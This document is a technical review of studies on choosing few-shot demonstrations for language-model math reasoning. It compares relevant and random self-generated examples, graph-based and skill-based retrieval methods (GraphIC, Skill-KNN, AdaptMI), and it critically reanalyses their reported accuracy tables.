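Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant or Random*, tested whether the invented problems help because they are relevant. They used the prompt of Yasunaga and colleagues, changing only the kind of problem it requests. One version requests problems that are "N/A" (not applicable) to the query, and others request random math problems, random non-math problems, or random biology problems. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 500 test questions from each dataset, in three separate draws. The last two columns give the average cosine similarity between the invented problems and the query.

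| Requested problems | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, MATH | Similarity, GSM8K | Similarity, MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | 71.5 | 33.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| "N/A" to the query | 75.5 | 36.1 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Random math | 75.1 | 36.3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Random, not math | 76.3 | 34.1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Random biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Relevant problems gave the lowest accuracy on both datasets. On GSM8K, accuracy was 3.8 points higher with biology problems, such as explaining photosynthesis, and the biology problems did better in all three draws. On MATH, their lead was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance, and the relevant problems did slightly better in one of the three draws.

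The GSM8K result is robust. It held for two paraphrased prompts, for three invented problems instead of five, and for five more models, where biology problems led relevant ones by 2 to 4 points:

| Accuracy on GSM8K | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | 45.1 | 69.5 | 74.8 | 86.5 | 90.7 |
| Random biology | 47.1 | 73.5 | 77.6 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
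| Fixed math problems, checked by hand | 55.5 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 91.1 | 94.2 |
| Fixed biology problems, checked by hand | 56.1 | 76.8 | 81.0 | 90.6 | 94.5 |

Qin and colleagues attribute the deficit to wrong solutions. They read 50 invented problems of each kind from MATH and found that 62% of the relevant ones had correct solutions, compared with 72% of the "N/A" ones and 86% of the random math ones. A relevant problem tends to be as hard as the query, and the model fails at it for the same reasons it fails at the query.

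One query asks how many pairs of positive integers A and B satisfy AAA + BBB = 666 in base 7. As AAA in base 7 is 57 × A, the condition is A + B = 6, which has five solutions. For this query, GPT-3.5 invented a problem in which two three-digit numbers add up to 777 in some base, reversing one of them makes the sum 888, and the task is to find the base. No base works, because reversing a three-digit number in base b changes it by a multiple of b² − 1, but 888 and 777 differ by b² + b + 1, which lies strictly between b² − 1 and 2(b² − 1). The "N/A" problem for the same query was to solve 2x + 5 = 10, which the model is very unlikely to get wrong.

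To test this explanation, Qin and colleagues took the invented problems from the model's output and used them as ordinary demonstrations. They then replaced the answers with GPT-4's, which were mostly correct, in one version and with random numbers in another.

| Dataset and kind of problem | Original answers | GPT-4's answers | Random numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, relevant | 71.2 | 75.2 | 70.0 |
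| GSM8K, "N/A" | 73.8 | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K, random math | 72.0 | 75.6 | 68.4 |
| MATH, relevant | 37.0 | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| MATH, "N/A" | 39.8 | 41.2 | 38.0 |
| MATH, random math | 39.2 | 40.0 | 37.8 |

With answers corrected by GPT-4, accuracy on GSM8K was equal for all three kinds of example problem. On MATH, the relevant problems moved from last to first. The correction raised accuracy by 7.4 points with relevant problems and by 0.8 with random math problems.

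Qin and colleagues conclude that the correctness of self-written examples is the key factor and their relevance is not. Their data support the claim about correctness better than the claim about relevance. On MATH, corrected relevant problems beat corrected random ones by 4.4 points. The scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 questions. If so, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, which is weak evidence that relevance matters and no evidence against it.

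GSM8K is also poorly suited to detecting a benefit from relevant examples. Its problems need only basic arithmetic, so a demonstration rarely supplies a method the model lacks. That would explain why Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same when prompted for "similar and correct" examples (80.3%) as for "different and correct" ones (80.6%). Qin and colleagues ran that comparison only on GSM8K.

The paper also measures relevance in a way that can miss a shared method. It uses cosine similarity between embeddings, first of the problems and then, in an appendix, of the written solutions, and both capture closeness of wording. Nobody checked whether the invented problem needed the same method as the query, and the base-7 case, where the two share a topic but not a method, suggests that often it did not.

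The experiments also lack a zero-shot baseline, which Qin and colleagues left out because Yasunaga and colleagues had already compared analogical prompting with it. Yasunaga's team reported a zero-shot score of 75.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K, and in Qin's experiments the model scored within a point of that with all four kinds of irrelevant problem. So the photosynthesis problems may not have helped at all. If so, irrelevant problems don't change the model's accuracy, and relevant ones with faulty solutions reduce it. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI updated GPT-3.5-turbo over time and the two teams used different test questions.

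Random answers lowered accuracy by only 1.0 to 3.6 points in the table above, whereas shuffled answers lowered GPT-3's accuracy on MultiArith by 75 points. GPT-3.5-turbo may rely less on its demonstrations than GPT-3 did, since it can already lay out a solution. If so, correctness matters somewhat less for the later model than the conclusion implies. But random answers did more harm in another test, which used fixed prompts and averaged accuracy over GSM8K and MATH. There, they lowered accuracy from 56.3% to 50.9% when the examples were math problems and from 56.4% to 51.3% when they were biology problems.

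Outside mathematics, the results were mixed. On five reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier language models did poorly, accuracy averaged 63.2% with relevant problems, 61.9% with "N/A" problems and 56.4% with random problems unrelated to reasoning. The largest gap was on questions about the order of events in time, where accuracy was 60.0% with relevant problems and 44.3% with the unrelated ones. But relevant problems gave the lowest accuracy on three other sets: CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge (70.8%), MBPP, a set of short programming tasks (58.2%), and GPQA, a set of very hard graduate-level questions (31.6%). On each of these, accuracy was 2.4 to 2.8 points higher with the best kind of irrelevant problem.

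### Checking the examples first

The best results on GSM8K came from fixed sets of five problems that GPT-3.5 invented once and Qin and colleagues checked by hand. GPT-3.5's accuracy there was 75.7% with the math problems and 77.9% with the biology problems. On the harder MATH dataset, the math problems did slightly better, with 36.8% against 34.9%. The fixed sets also take less computation than analogical prompting, because the model does not have to write new problems for every query.

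Later methods build in some of this advice. *GRAD* (2025) trains a model to write short demonstrations for each query. Its prompt allows 300 tokens for two examples, which must be factually correct and differ significantly in context and reasoning steps. It also forbids repeating one problem with new numbers. Short problems are easier to solve correctly, as Auto-CoT's filter had already shown, but telling the model to be correct does not guarantee that its examples are.

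*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* replaces the human check with a vote. The model solves each pool question several times, and the program measures how far the answers disagree. If a share p_c of the K attempts gives answer c, the disagreement is

H = −(1 / ln K) Σ p_c ln p_c.

H is 0 when all the attempts agree and 1 when they all differ. If four of five attempts agree, H is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) / ln 5 = 0.31. The program keeps a question only if H is below a threshold, and stores one of the solutions that led to the majority answer. The stored answers were correct for 91.4% of the GSM8K questions that passed, 96.3% on SVAMP, 97.1% on AQuA and 100% on MultiArith.

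Such a vote cannot catch a misreading that the model makes every time, as it may well do with "the rest" in the potato problems. It also favours easy questions, because the attempts agree on those, so the pool may lack examples of harder methods.

The clean pool barely improved accuracy. Compared with zero-shot prompting, it led to two more correct answers out of 100 on SVAMP and one more on GSM8K. It did slightly worse than zero-shot on AQuA, and every method already scored 100% on MultiArith. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* concludes that demonstrations must be relevant to the query as well as correct. Its experiments do not establish this, because the only kind of relevance tested was word overlap, which scored the same as random selection. They leave open whether correct demonstrations that use the solution method the query needs would do better.

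## Retrieving by solution method instead of wording

A correct demonstration can still mislead a model if its method does not suit the query, so it makes sense to retrieve problems that are solved the same way. A program can identify the method for each problem in the example pool from its written solution, but the query's method is unknown until someone solves it, and by then a model that has solved it does not need a demonstration.

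Every approach therefore relies on a guess at the query's solution method. An embedding model can learn to predict the calculation from the wording by training on pairs of problems that are worded differently but share a calculation. A language model can write a draft solution to the query, and a program can then search the pool for similar solutions. With less computation, the language model can just name the skill that the query seems to need. The guess need not be fully right, since a draft with an arithmetic slip still contains the right operations. RetICL also seemed to match methods in some cases, but only as a by-product of its rewards.

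### Computational graphs

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Analogy*, represent a method as a computational graph, which links each operation to the operation that uses its result. One of their test problems concerns two series of books. A "Scientist" book costs 2.5 yuan and an "Inventor" book 4 yuan. Someone pays 22 yuan in total and gets 4 Scientist books, and the question is how many Inventor books there are. The graph is:

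```
      2.5   4
         \ /
     22   ×
       \ /
        −   4
         \ /
          ÷
```

The multiplication gives 10 yuan for the Scientist books, the subtraction leaves 12 yuan, and the division gives 3 Inventor books. Another problem asks how many 4-litre jars can be filled from a 50-litre tank after someone takes out 6 buckets of 5 litres. It has the same graph, (50 − 5 × 6) ÷ 4 = 5. When Yang and colleagues searched with ordinary BGE embeddings, every problem they retrieved was about books, and none had the same graph.

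They then trained BGE further so that problems with the same graph get nearby embeddings. The training data was a random quarter of Math23k, about 5,000 problems, whose graphs come with the collection. For each problem qᵢ, a program finds another problem qᵢ⁺ with an identical graph, and drops qᵢ if there is none. The model processes 16 such pairs at a time and minimizes this loss, where s is the cosine between two embeddings:

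L = −(1/16) Σᵢ ln [ exp(s(qᵢ, qᵢ⁺)/τ) / Dᵢ ]

Dᵢ adds up the same exponential for qᵢ paired with each of the 31 other problems in the batch, including the partner. The fraction is the partner's share of this total, so the loss falls when the partner moves closer to qᵢ or the other 30 problems move away. Because τ is 0.05, raising a cosine by 0.1 makes its term e² ≈ 7.4 times as large. If all 31 cosines are equal, the share is 1/31 and the loss is 3.43. If the partner has a cosine of 0.8 and the rest have 0.6, the share is 1/(1 + 30e⁻⁴) = 0.65 and the loss is 0.44.

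The trained model still takes only the text of a problem as input, so it must rely on phrases that tend to go with a certain calculation. After training, retrieval works exactly like nearest-neighbour retrieval and takes no more compute per query.

Yang and colleagues tested it with eight demonstrations on six collections. Ape210k contains about 210,000 elementary problems in Chinese, and Calc-Ape210k is an English version of it. Qwen2.5 models answered the Chinese problems and Llama 3 models answered the English ones, except at the smallest size, where Qwen2.5-0.5B answered both.

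| Answering models | Demonstrations | Math23k | Ape210k | GSM8K | MathQA | Calc-Ape210k | AQuA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | Random | 28.9 | 19.2 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 12.0 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
| | Text similarity | 43.1 | 39.7 | 21.2 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 16.9 | 27.6 |
| | Graph retriever | 57.6 | 49.2 | 22.7 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 18.9 | 34.3 |
| 1B / 1.5B | Random | 50.3 | 32.7 | 38.6 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 14.2 | 29.3 |
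| | Text similarity | 58.7 | 50.4 | 38.7 | 45.9 | 20.4 | 29.9 | 40.7 |
| | Graph retriever | 66.6 | 59.2 | 40.7 | 47.3 | 31.3 | 37.4 | 47.1 |
| 3B | Random | 68.0 | 44.3 | 71.4 | 52.9 | 32.6 | 46.9 | 52.7 |
| | Text similarity | 73.1 | 54.6 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 31.5 | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| | Graph retriever | 78.3 | 59.9 | 71.9 | 64.3 | 39.8 | 50.6 | 60.8 |
| 8B / 7B | Random | 83.9 | 62.8 | 80.1 | 51.3 | 30.6 | 49.6 | 59.7 |
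| | Text similarity | 87.6 | 73.8 | 80.4 | 66.4 | 39.5 | 49.6 | 66.2 |
| | Graph retriever | 90.4 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 66.8 | 46.5 | 53.1 | 68.8 |
| 70B / 72B | Random | 84.7 | 68.9 | 84.7 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 59.8 | 66.3 |
| | Text similarity | 90.9 | 79.5 | 86.0 | 68.5 | 47.9 | 64.2 | 72.8 |
| | Graph retriever | 92.4 | 80.9 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 53.5 | 64.2 | 74.4 |

(The paper prints 27.6 as the average for random selection with the 1B and 1.5B models, but the six scores average 29.3. This also lowers the largest gain over random selection from the 19.5 points in the paper to 17.8.)

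The graph retriever's average lead over text similarity shrinks from 6.7 points with the smallest models to 1.6 with the largest. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve more problems on their own and so depend less on similar examples. However, text similarity beats random selection by 6.5 points with the largest models, compared with 9.0 with the smallest. Larger models still benefit from retrieved examples but gain little more when the retriever also matches the graph.

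Nearly all of the lead over text similarity comes from Math23k, Ape210k and Calc-Ape210k. With the 0.5B model, the graph retriever gained between 9.5 and 14.5 points on these three and at most 2.0 on the others. One likely reason is that solutions in these three datasets are bare equations, such as x = (5 × 1000) − 2000, so a demonstration with the same graph shows the model the equation it has to write, except for the numbers. The solutions in GSM8K, MathQA and AQuA are worked out in text.

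### Why GSM8K barely moved and MathQA did

With the 8B model, GSM8K accuracy was 80.1% with random examples, 80.4% with similar wording and 79.2% with the graph retriever. The unpaired standard error of the difference between two of these scores is about 1.6 points, so the scores are not detectably different. Yang and colleagues don't explain the GSM8K results specifically, and their general explanation is that stronger models need less help. That doesn't fit, because the 1B model got about 60% of GSM8K problems wrong and the graph retriever still raised its score by only 2.1 points over random selection.

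A better explanation is that GSM8K's pool probably holds few problems with the same complete graph as the query, because its solutions are long and it has few near-duplicates. A partial match shares only basic operations that the model can already perform. The model's errors more likely come from relating the quantities in the story incorrectly, and a solved problem with another story does little to correct that.

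The retriever's training on short Chinese problems might also be to blame, but another experiment by Yang and colleagues makes this less likely. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite 5,000 GSM8K training problems, keeping each problem's graph but changing its details, numbers and sentence structure, and trained a retriever on the pairs of original and rewritten problems. With examples chosen by this retriever, the 1B model scored 39.4% on GSM8K, compared with 38.7% using ordinary text similarity, so even training the retriever on GSM8K itself did not help the 1B model much.

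That experiment also shows that the method can work without labelled graphs. Averaged over the four English collections, the 1B model scored 33.7% with text similarity, 37.1% with the retriever trained on rewritten problems and 39.2% with the one trained on labelled graphs. Yang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's rewrites kept more of the original sentence structure than the labelled pairs did, so the retriever may have learned to match sentence structure instead of graphs.

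On MathQA, text similarity alone took the 8B model from 51.3% to 66.4%, and the graph retriever added only 0.4 points. The reason is that MathQA contains near-duplicate problems, which Fu, Peng and colleagues had also found, as had Jie and Lu. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about the "banker's gain", an old term from commercial arithmetic. It asks for the present worth of a sum due in 3 years at 10% if the gain is 36 rupees. The pool has the same question with 2 years and 24 rupees. The present worth is the gain divided by (rate × time)², so the answers are 36 / 0.3² = 400 and 24 / 0.2² = 600. A model can take the formula from the retrieved solution even if the term never appeared in its training data. MathQA problems that share their wording also share their graph, so a graph retriever has little to improve.

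### Retrieving with the true graphs

Math23k comes with the graph of every test question, so Yang and colleagues could also measure how much a perfect guess of the method would be worth. They wrote each graph as a string and retrieved the pool problems whose strings were the fewest edits away from the query's. With the 1.5B model the results were:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy on Math23k |
| --- | --- |
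| Random | 50.3 |
| Text similarity | 58.7 |
| Trained graph retriever | 66.6 |
| True graphs | 68.2 |

The trained retriever closed 7.9 points of the 9.5-point gap between choosing examples by text similarity and choosing them by true graph. The remaining 1.6 points could be due to chance with 1,000 questions, so the graph the retriever predicts from wording alone is about as useful as the true graph. The true-graph score, which Yang and colleagues call an upper bound, limits only methods that select by graph, so another way of choosing examples might score higher.

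The model still got 31.8% of the questions wrong when its demonstrations matched the true graph as closely as the pool allowed. In a task that asks only for an equation, such demonstrations show the model the equation's structure, but it must still put the right number in each place.

The trained graph retriever also works when the examples and the test problems come from different datasets. SuperCLUE-Math6, a Chinese test of multi-step problems, has no training set, so Yang and colleagues drew examples from Ape210k. The 0.5B model scored 18.6% with random examples, 20.6% with text similarity and 27.2% with the graph retriever.

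### GraphIC

A retriever that reads only the query's wording cannot work out a method that the wording does not suggest. GraphIC, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues, in *GraphIC*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, has the language model attempt the query first. (This Fu is not the author of the complexity study cited earlier.) The model then rewrites its draft as lines of code in a fixed format. One of their examples is a GSM8K problem in which Marissa hikes a 12-mile trail. She walks 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second, and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall, so how fast must she walk the rest? In GraphIC's format, a correct draft would look like this:

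```
miles_done  = [add](4, 2)
miles_left  = [minus](12, miles_done)
total_hours = [divide](12, 4)
hours_done  = [add](1, 1)
hours_left  = [minus](total_hours, hours_done)
speed       = [divide](miles_left, hours_left)
```

A program turns each line into a node labelled with its operation and draws an arrow wherever one line uses the result of another. It discards the numbers and names, so the graph doesn't mention hiking. The model converts the stored solutions to the pool problems in the same way.

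To score a candidate, GraphIC asks which operations tend to follow which in its solution, and whether the same successions occur in the query's draft. Let xᵢ be the embedding of the operation at step i, and zᵢ the sum of the embeddings of the operations that feed into it. For each candidate, GraphIC finds the matrix W, with the sum of its squared entries fixed at 1, that maximizes

Σᵢ zᵢᵀ W xᵢ

over the candidate's steps. The candidate's score is the same sum with the same W, taken over the query's steps instead.

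The matrix W is easiest to picture if each operation has its own axis, which makes it a table with a row for the earlier operation and a column for the later one. In the envelope problem in the table below, the only pair of successive operations is subtraction then division, so W has a 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. In Marissa's graph, the last division follows two subtractions, which gives a score of 2. Ordinary BERT embeddings retrieved the first two candidates for her problem, and GraphIC retrieved the last two.

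| Candidate | Successions in its solution | Score for Marissa's problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jeannie hikes 12 miles at 4 mph and returns at 6 mph. How long does it take? | Two divisions feed an addition | 0 |
| Three runners share a relay. How long is the race? | Subtraction feeds a multiplication, and three multiplications feed an addition | 0 |
| Rachel has 8 hours to stuff 1,500 envelopes and does 135 and 141 in the first two. How many per hour must she do now? | Two subtractions feed a division | 2 |
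| Nine toys cost $52, one of them costs $12 and the rest cost the same. How much is one of the rest? | Two subtractions feed a division | 2 |

With the two problems about hiking and running as examples, the model counted an hour that Marissa had not walked and concluded she had no time left. With the problems about envelopes and toys, it found the right answer, 6 miles per hour.

In the full version, the sum zᵢ also includes operations from further back, and a weight λ controls how much each step depends on the starting steps of the solution. The embeddings have 768 numbers and a solution rarely has more than ten steps, which is too little data to determine a full 768 × 768 matrix, so GraphIC restricts W to the product of two vectors, W = αβᵀ.

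The score depends on which problem is the demonstration and which is being solved. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version with longer appendices, illustrate this with two problems about ages. In the first, Jayden will be half of Ernesto's age in 3 years, Ernesto is 11, and Jayden's age is (11 + 3) / 2 − 3 = 4. The second requires the same kind of calculation, (28 + 6) / 2 − 6 = 11, and then asks how long that person must wait to turn 25, which is 14 years. The second solution contains every step of the first, so it is a good demonstration for the first problem, but the first solution lacks the last step of the second. Cosine similarity cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

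### What GraphIC gained

Fu, Wang and colleagues compared GraphIC with ten other ways of choosing eight demonstrations, including random selection and four trained retrievers. The test sets were GSM8K, AQuA, MBPP's programming tasks and ProofWriter's logic puzzles.

| Model and test | Random | Nearest by BERT embedding | Best of the ten | GraphIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 92.90 | 93.02 | 93.32 | 93.48 |
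| GPT-4o-mini, AQuA | 71.58 | 66.93 | 72.44 | 73.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MBPP | 72.76 | 74.20 | 74.60 | 75.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 64.90 | 65.25 | 69.50 | 70.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 78.86 | 74.15 | 79.30 | 79.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AQuA | 53.15 | 50.39 | 54.33 | 57.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 57.72 | 60.80 | 62.40 | 61.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ProofWriter | 76.10 | 73.75 | 81.25 | 84.25 |

GraphIC came first in seven of the eight rows. The paper's text reports larger leads on GSM8K and AQuA than these scores support, such as 3.57 points instead of 0.68 on GSM8K with Llama. The clearest gain over random selection is 8.2 points on ProofWriter with Llama, close to three standard errors. With GraphIC's examples instead of random ones, Llama answered about 11 more of AQuA's 254 questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini about 5 more, so both gains could be due to chance.

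On GSM8K, Llama scored 5.8 points higher with examples chosen by GraphIC than with the examples nearest by BERT embedding, but only 1.1 points higher than with random examples. Most of the 5.8-point gain came from avoiding similarly worded examples, which did worse than random ones. Yan and colleagues also found that similar wording hurt Llama 3 8B. Comparing GraphIC only with text similarity would therefore overstate the benefit of matching the solution method.

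In an ablation with Llama, embedding the code-like solution steps as plain text, instead of the problem, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 74.15% to 78.31%, and the graph with its special score added another 1.7 points. On AQuA, the solution steps added only 0.4 points, while the graph and score added 6.7. But an intermediate version with the new score and no look-back to the starting steps fell to 49.21% on AQuA, lower than plain text similarity. Swings this large suggest that AQuA is too small to show which parts matter most.

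In the 2024 version, 76.42% of Llama's drafts on GSM8K had the right answer, and the final accuracy was 79.98%. When the draft was wrong, GraphIC's final answer was right 43.08% of the time, compared with 40.83% for DQ-LoRe, one of the trained retrievers, and 38.58% for choosing the longest solutions. Fu, Wang and colleagues call this a significant advantage, but on the 311 questions with wrong drafts, GraphIC got 7 more right than DQ-LoRe and 14 more than choosing the longest solutions.

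These percentages also imply a loss that the paper does not discuss. With GraphIC's demonstrations, Llama answered 1,055 questions correctly, including 134 of the 311 it had failed in the draft. The other 921 were among the 1,008 it had already solved, so it got 87 of those wrong, for a net gain of 47 questions. Some of this is ordinary variation between two attempts with different prompts.

GraphIC takes about 1.5 hours to convert the GSM8K pool and 0.4 seconds to retrieve examples for each query. DQ-LoRe needs 20 hours of preparation and 16 hours of training.

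### Describing the skill in words

Drafting a full solution is an indirect way to learn which operations a problem needs. *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning* (An, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called Skill-KNN. For each problem, a language model writes one sentence describing the required skill, and an ordinary embedding model compares these descriptions instead of the problems. The prompt for the descriptions contains 16 examples written by hand.

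An and colleagues worked mainly on turning questions into SQL. For a question about how many different colleges a certain football team's players come from, the description of the task is to join two tables and count the distinct values in a column. It leaves out football and colleges, so the retriever searches for other questions that need a join and a count. An and colleagues checked 100 descriptions by hand and found 86 fully correct, 12 nearly correct and 2 wrong.

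A description's wording changes with the order of the 16 examples, so the model writes five descriptions per question, with the examples shuffled each time. One version of Skill-KNN averages the embeddings of the five descriptions. Another uses the highest cosine similarity between any description of the query and any description of the candidate.

Skill-KNN improved accuracy on Spider, a set of 1,034 questions about databases that do not occur in the example pool. With GPT-4, accuracy was 76.1% with random examples, 76.7% with nearest neighbours and 81.3% with Skill-KNN. With an older model, text-chat-davinci-002, the same three methods gave 72.9%, 73.0% and 76.8%, and the highest-cosine version of Skill-KNN reached 78.3%. Retrieving by similarity to the correct SQL, which is unavailable in practice, gave 78.6%. As with the true graphs on Math23k, retrieving by an estimate of the solution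 method was almost as accurate as retrieving by the correct one.

### Choosing a skill from a list

Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, dispense with embeddings. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4 gives each training problem a short skill name. This produced about 500 different names for GSM8K and 5,000 for MATH.
2. GPT-4 groups the names into broader skills, 22 for GSM8K and 117 for MATH, and relabels every training problem with one of them.
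3. The model reads a query and picks the most fitting skill from the list.
4. A program draws the demonstrations at random from the training problems with that skill.

The grouping is needed because the initial labels are too specific. One geometry problem was labeled "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation", which would match almost nothing else, and the second pass shortened this to "understanding of triangles". The result is rather crude for GSM8K. Its list contains both "multiplication and addition" and "addition and multiplication", and both "percentage calculation" and "percentage calculations", so two problems with the same method can end up in different groups.

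On MATH, GPT-4 scored 53.88% with eight examples of the same skill as the question, 50.31% with eight from the same subject, such as geometry or algebra, and 50.30% with the most complex examples. The 3.6-point gap between same-skill and same-subject examples is more than three standard errors on 5,000 questions. Didolkar and colleagues highlight an 11.6-point gain over the standard fixed prompt, which scored 42.2%, but most of that gain comes from using MATH's own training problems. Mixtral, a weaker model, also gained from GPT-4's skill labels, scoring 28.44% with same-skill examples and 26.14% with same-subject ones.

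In one of their cases, examples that shared a skill with the query supplied an idea GPT-4 had missed. The task was to find the cube root of −25, rounded up to the next integer. With same-subject examples, GPT-4 wrote that the cube root of −25 is not a real number and that the expression is undefined. The examples chosen under the label "exponent and root skills" included one that simplifies a cube root and one that rounds up a series of square roots. With these, GPT-4 calculated the cube root as about −2.92 and gave the correct answer, −2.

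A single label can also miss part of the problem. In another case, GPT-4 was given counting examples and counted correctly, but it made a geometry error, getting the number of diagonals of a hexagon wrong. Didolkar and colleagues suggest giving each problem several labels as a next step.

### The same comparison on GSM8K

All four methods (the graph retriever, GraphIC, Skill-KNN and the skill labels) have been run on GSM8K, which allows a rough comparison. The last column is for the method named in the first column.

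| Method | Answering model | Random | Text similarity | Matched by method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph retriever | Llama 3 8B | 80.1 | 80.4 | 79.2 |
| Graph retriever | Llama 3 70B | 84.7 | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| GraphIC | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.9 | 74.2 | 80.0 |
| GraphIC | GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.8 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| GraphIC | GPT-4o-mini | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Skill-KNN | text-chat-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
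| Skill labels | GPT-4 | 92.9 | not tested | 94.3 |

Matching the solution method beat random selection in six of the seven rows, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. Hardly any of these gaps would be significant alone, but together they suggest a real gain of perhaps one point. That estimate may be too high, because each row comes from the team that invented the retrieval technique being tested. When Fu, Wang and colleagues ran Skill-KNN as a baseline for GraphIC, it scored below random selection with Llama (77.56% against 78.86%) and GPT-4o-mini (92.34% against 92.90%), and above it only with GPT-3.5-turbo (81.50% against 80.76%).

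Didolkar and colleagues report one large gain over a similarity method on GSM8K. With GPT-3.5-turbo, choosing examples by skill label scored 82.03%, compared with 76.8% for Retrieval-RSD, which chooses them by cosine similarity in a learned space. But random examples gave the same model 80.76% in the GraphIC experiments. Either Retrieval-RSD does worse than random selection or the set-ups differ, and we can't tell which without a random baseline for GPT-3.5-turbo in the same study.

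### Skill-matched examples and small models

The gains from skill labels were in GPT-4 and Mixtral. *AdaptMI* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled each question with up to five skills, and a program drew one training problem for each skill. The paper compared these examples with five random ones and with the five fixed ones that Qwen's developers use in their own tests. Each table cell gives accuracy on MATH, then on GSM8K.

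| Model | Fixed | Random | Skill-matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.8 / 71.5 | 53.3 / 70.9 | 53.0 / 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6 / 84.7 | 66.1 / 84.9 | 66.9 / 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7 / 91.7 | 74.4 / 91.1 | 74.4 / 91.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8 / 26.8 | 13.7 / 19.3 | 13.4 / 13.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2 / 75.8 | 41.3 / 76.2 | 45.9 / 71.7 |

Skill-matched examples made almost no difference on MATH, but on GSM8K three of the five models scored 4 to 13 points lower with them than with the fixed prompt.

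To find out why, He and colleagues separated the questions that a model finds easy from those it finds difficult. The model first answers with the fixed examples. A second model with 8 billion parameters, trained to judge solutions, then scores each step from 0 to 1. The question counts as difficult if the last step or the average scores 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scores 0.7 or less. No stored answer is needed. On MATH this rule caught 92% of the wrong answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 30% of the answers it flagged were in fact right. The same model's accuracy on the two groups was:

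| Questions | Fixed | Random | Skill-matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, difficult | 24.1 | 21.9 | 31.2 |
| MATH, easy | 84.6 | 80.1 | 71.8 |
| GSM8K, difficult | 45.2 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| GSM8K, easy | 96.3 | 90.6 | 83.2 |

He and colleagues find that skill-matched examples score 13.1 points lower than the fixed ones on the easy GSM8K questions. This comparison overstates the harm because a question counts as easy if the answer with the fixed examples looked right, so any other prompt is bound to do worse on this group. Random examples are a fairer comparison because they were not used to sort the questions. Compared with random examples, skill-matched examples scored 7.4 points lower on the easy GSM8K questions and 1.9 points higher on the difficult ones. On MATH, they scored 8.3 points lower on the easy questions and 9.3 points higher on the difficult ones, though the MATH averages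 do not quite agree with the paper's overall scores.

A second test avoids the bias. He and colleagues graded the MATH questions by how many attempts Qwen2.5-3B needed to solve them without any examples. Level 1 questions took one attempt, level 2 took two, and level 5 questions remained unsolved after eight. Skill-matched examples did worse than fixed ones on levels 1 and 2, and better on levels 3 to 5. They also made the answers longer at every level. The pattern nearly vanished when the team used MATH's own difficulty levels, which people assigned, so the effect depends on how hard the questions are for the model.

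One question that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong with skill-matched examples concerns a point with two negative coordinates. The point lies 6 units from the x-axis, 15 from (8, 3) and √n from the origin, and the task is to find n. The y-coordinate is −6, so (x − 8)² = 225 − 81 = 144 and x is 20 or −4. Only −4 is negative, so n = 16 + 36 = 52. With the fixed examples, the model found both values of x and kept the right one. The skill-matched prompt had three examples about distances and midpoints, one about algebraic expressions and one about arithmetic. These suit the question, but the model focused on the algebra, overlooked the sign condition and chose the wrong value. On another question, trying small numbers was the quickest method, but examples full of equations led the model to set up a system it could not solve.

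### Matching only where the model struggles

The remedy, AdaptMI, keeps the fixed examples for easy questions and uses skill-matched ones only for difficult questions. A variant, AdaptMI+, uses GPT-4o-mini to identify the skills missing from the failed answer and draws examples only for those skills. The third column is a vote among five answers sampled with the fixed examples, with no example selection. Each cell again gives MATH, then GSM8K.

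| Model | Fixed | Vote of five | AdaptMI | AdaptMI+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.8 / 71.5 | 56.9 / 75.6 | 56.4 / 72.9 | 57.2 / 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6 / 84.7 | 68.9 / 87.0 | 67.8 / 87.4 | 69.1 / 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7 / 91.7 | 75.1 / 93.3 | 75.9 / 92.3 | 76.7 / 92.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8 / 26.8 | 19.4 / 29.9 | 16.2 / 23.2 | 19.8 / 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2 / 75.8 | 44.1 / 80.7 | 49.8 / 76.4 | 49.4 / 80.7 |

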